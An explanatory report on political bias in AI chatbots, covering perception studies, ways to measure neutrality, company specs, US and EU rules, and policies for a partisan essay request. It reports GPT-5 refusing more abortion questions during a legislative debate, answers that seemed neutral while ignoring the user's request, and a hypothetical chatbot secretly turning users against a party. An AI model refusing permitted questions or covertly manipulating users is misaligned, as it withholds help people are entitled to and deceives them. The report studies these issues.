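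On 18 of the 30 questions, both Republicans and Democrats saw nearly all the answers as left-leaning. People perceived the strongest slant in OpenAI's models, about four times as strong as in Google's. Models from Elon Musk's xAI came second, although the company advertises unbiased answers.

When the researchers told the models to be neutral, people found the answers less biased, rated their quality higher and trusted them more. On the death penalty, a neutral answer gave strong arguments from both sides and noted that states remain divided. Neutrality is fairly easy on questions of values. On questions of fact, Andrew Hall, one of the researchers, points out that being accurate and seeming neutral can conflict. He adds that a neutral stance can reinforce the status quo, which is also a kind of slant.

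| Meaning of "neutral" | How to check it | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides' requests get equal effort | Paired requests (Anthropic) | A false claim gets as good a defence as a true one |
| Answers stay objective however slanted the question is | Model grades for five faults (OpenAI) | Someone must decide what an objective answer is |
| Neither side's readers see a slant | Ratings from both parties (Harrison) | Accurate answers can look slanted |

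*We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* (Metaxa and Engler, 2026) cites research in which training models to be more truthful made them lean further left. Making a model look balanced could therefore make it less accurate.

Even-handedness is also hard to measure. In Anthropic's validation, two AI graders agreed at least 92% of the time on whether a pair of answers was even-handed, but human graders agreed only 85% of the time. The *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* traces some disagreement between AI graders to answers that sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. GPT-5 sometimes counted these as even-handed.

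### What companies promise and what the law requires

OpenAI wants ChatGPT to have no political bias, and its *Model Spec* commits the company not to let its models be used for manipulation or to erode participation in civic processes. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) still described the document as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. Anthropic wants Claude to avoid unsolicited political opinions, use neutral terms and give the best case for most viewpoints when asked.

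Metaxa and Engler report that Meta wants its models to explain both sides of a contentious issue. Google restricted Gemini's answers about the 2024 elections in the United States and India but has since moved to giving both sides.

Publishing rules for a model doesn't guarantee that the model will follow them. *SpecEval* (2025) audited 16 models against their developers' published rules. GPT-4.1 averaged 79% on OpenAI's rules but scored lower on avoiding political manipulation.

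US federal rules on political neutrality apply only to models that federal agencies buy. In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, White House budget director Vought (2025) told agencies how to carry out the July 2025 executive order behind these rules. The first principle, truth-seeking, requires accurate answers that acknowledge uncertainty. The second, ideological neutrality, forbids developers from intentionally building partisan judgments into a model's answers unless those judgments are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user".

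Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to write both principles into their purchasing policies, and the Department of Energy (2026) followed up in May with a letter to its purchasing staff. Agencies must ask vendors for basic documents and a way to report violations, and they may also ask for the results of bias tests such as paired prompts. The memo expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it. It does not mention hostility between parties, and its exception for prompted judgments allows a chatbot to write a partisan attack if a government employee asks for one.

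Article 5 of the EU AI Act prohibits AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. Hewitt and colleagues cite it as a legal reason for developers to distinguish harmful from helpful influence. The ban probably wouldn't cover a partisan essay that a user knowingly requested, and it would be hard to prove that a small drop in warmth toward a party is significant harm. It would more plausibly cover a chatbot that secretly tried to turn users against a party.

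### One request, three policies

Suppose a Democrat types "write me a piece on why the other party hates this country". Developers have at least three options.

Designers can let the chatbot **comply fully** when a user asks for a fierce essay arguing that Republicans despise America. This respects the user as an author, since people are entitled to publish such essays and do so every day. But the main claim is false about most of the tens of millions of people it describes. If the user posts the essay, it also reaches people who never asked for it.

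The chatbot can **comply using accurate arguments and no dehumanizing claims**. It writes an equally forceful essay arguing that particular Republican policies harm the country, citing votes and statements that a reader can check. It aims its criticism at the politicians responsible, and tells the user that it left out the claim about hatred because the evidence doesn't support it.

The user gets a usable argument but may resent the edit. The essay could still mislead, because every fact in it supports one side. It may change the user's opinions more than a crude attack would, since facts mattered more than validation in Rathje and colleagues' experiments. The chatbot can reduce this risk by noting that the essay presents one side's case and offering the strongest reply to it.

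The chatbot could **answer with both sides' views**, explaining how each party's supporters think about patriotism and why each side doubts the other's. This would do the most to correct his beliefs if he read it. But he asked for an essay, and this is close to a refusal, so he may conclude that the chatbot favours Republicans and ask a different one.

| Policy | What it serves | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
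| Comply fully | The user's freedom to say what he likes | Accuracy, and fairness to the people described |
| Accurate grounds only | His freedom to argue, and accuracy | Some of the rhetoric he wanted, and balance |
| Both sides' views | Understanding of the other party | The task he set, and possibly the user |

The second policy is the best default for a writing request because it lets him argue his case but keeps out the false claim. If he had asked a question, such as "Why do Republicans hate this country?", the third would be better, because he would be asking for an explanation and an honest one involves both sides. Under any policy, a Republican who makes the same request about Democrats should get the same treatment, which the paired-prompt method can check.

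### Measuring the effect on feelings

None of the companies' published tests measure how users feel about the other party, but a company with millions of users could measure this in a randomized trial. It would invite people who already ask its chatbot about politics and give a random half of the volunteers a changed version, such as one trained harder against sycophancy. Both groups would rate each party, and each party's voters, on a feeling thermometer before the trial, right after it and a month later.

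This trial would need far fewer people if it enrolled only users who ask about politics. With about 560 of them per group, it could detect a 2-point difference, as could the trial that would settle premise 4. If the company enrolled all kinds of users and only one in ten asked about politics, the average difference would shrink to 0.2 points, and detecting it would take about 56,000 people per group.

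The company would also have to track who drops out. People who dislike the less agreeable version may stop using it and skip the final survey, and if these are the most hostile partisans, the version will look better than it is. Asking about people's beliefs and support for political violence would help identify treatments that raise warmth but do harm in other ways, as some did in the megastudy by Voelkel and colleagues.

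Running such a trial for every update would be slow, and chatbots change often. Metaxa and Engler's monitoring project, AI Watchman, asks models the same questions every week. It found that GPT-5 refused more questions about abortion in September 2025, while Texas legislators were debating a bill on abortion medication, and that refusals returned to normal a week later. A trial in one month may therefore reveal little about the chatbot people use the next month.

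A company could use automated scores between trials if it first checked them against changes in users' feelings toward the other party. It could grade a trial's conversations for escalation and see whether the version with lower scores also left users warmer. It should compare the two randomly assigned versions rather than individual users, because people who write angrier messages tend to get angrier answers. If the lower-scoring version left users warmer in several such trials, the score would be a reasonable substitute for measuring their feelings between trials.
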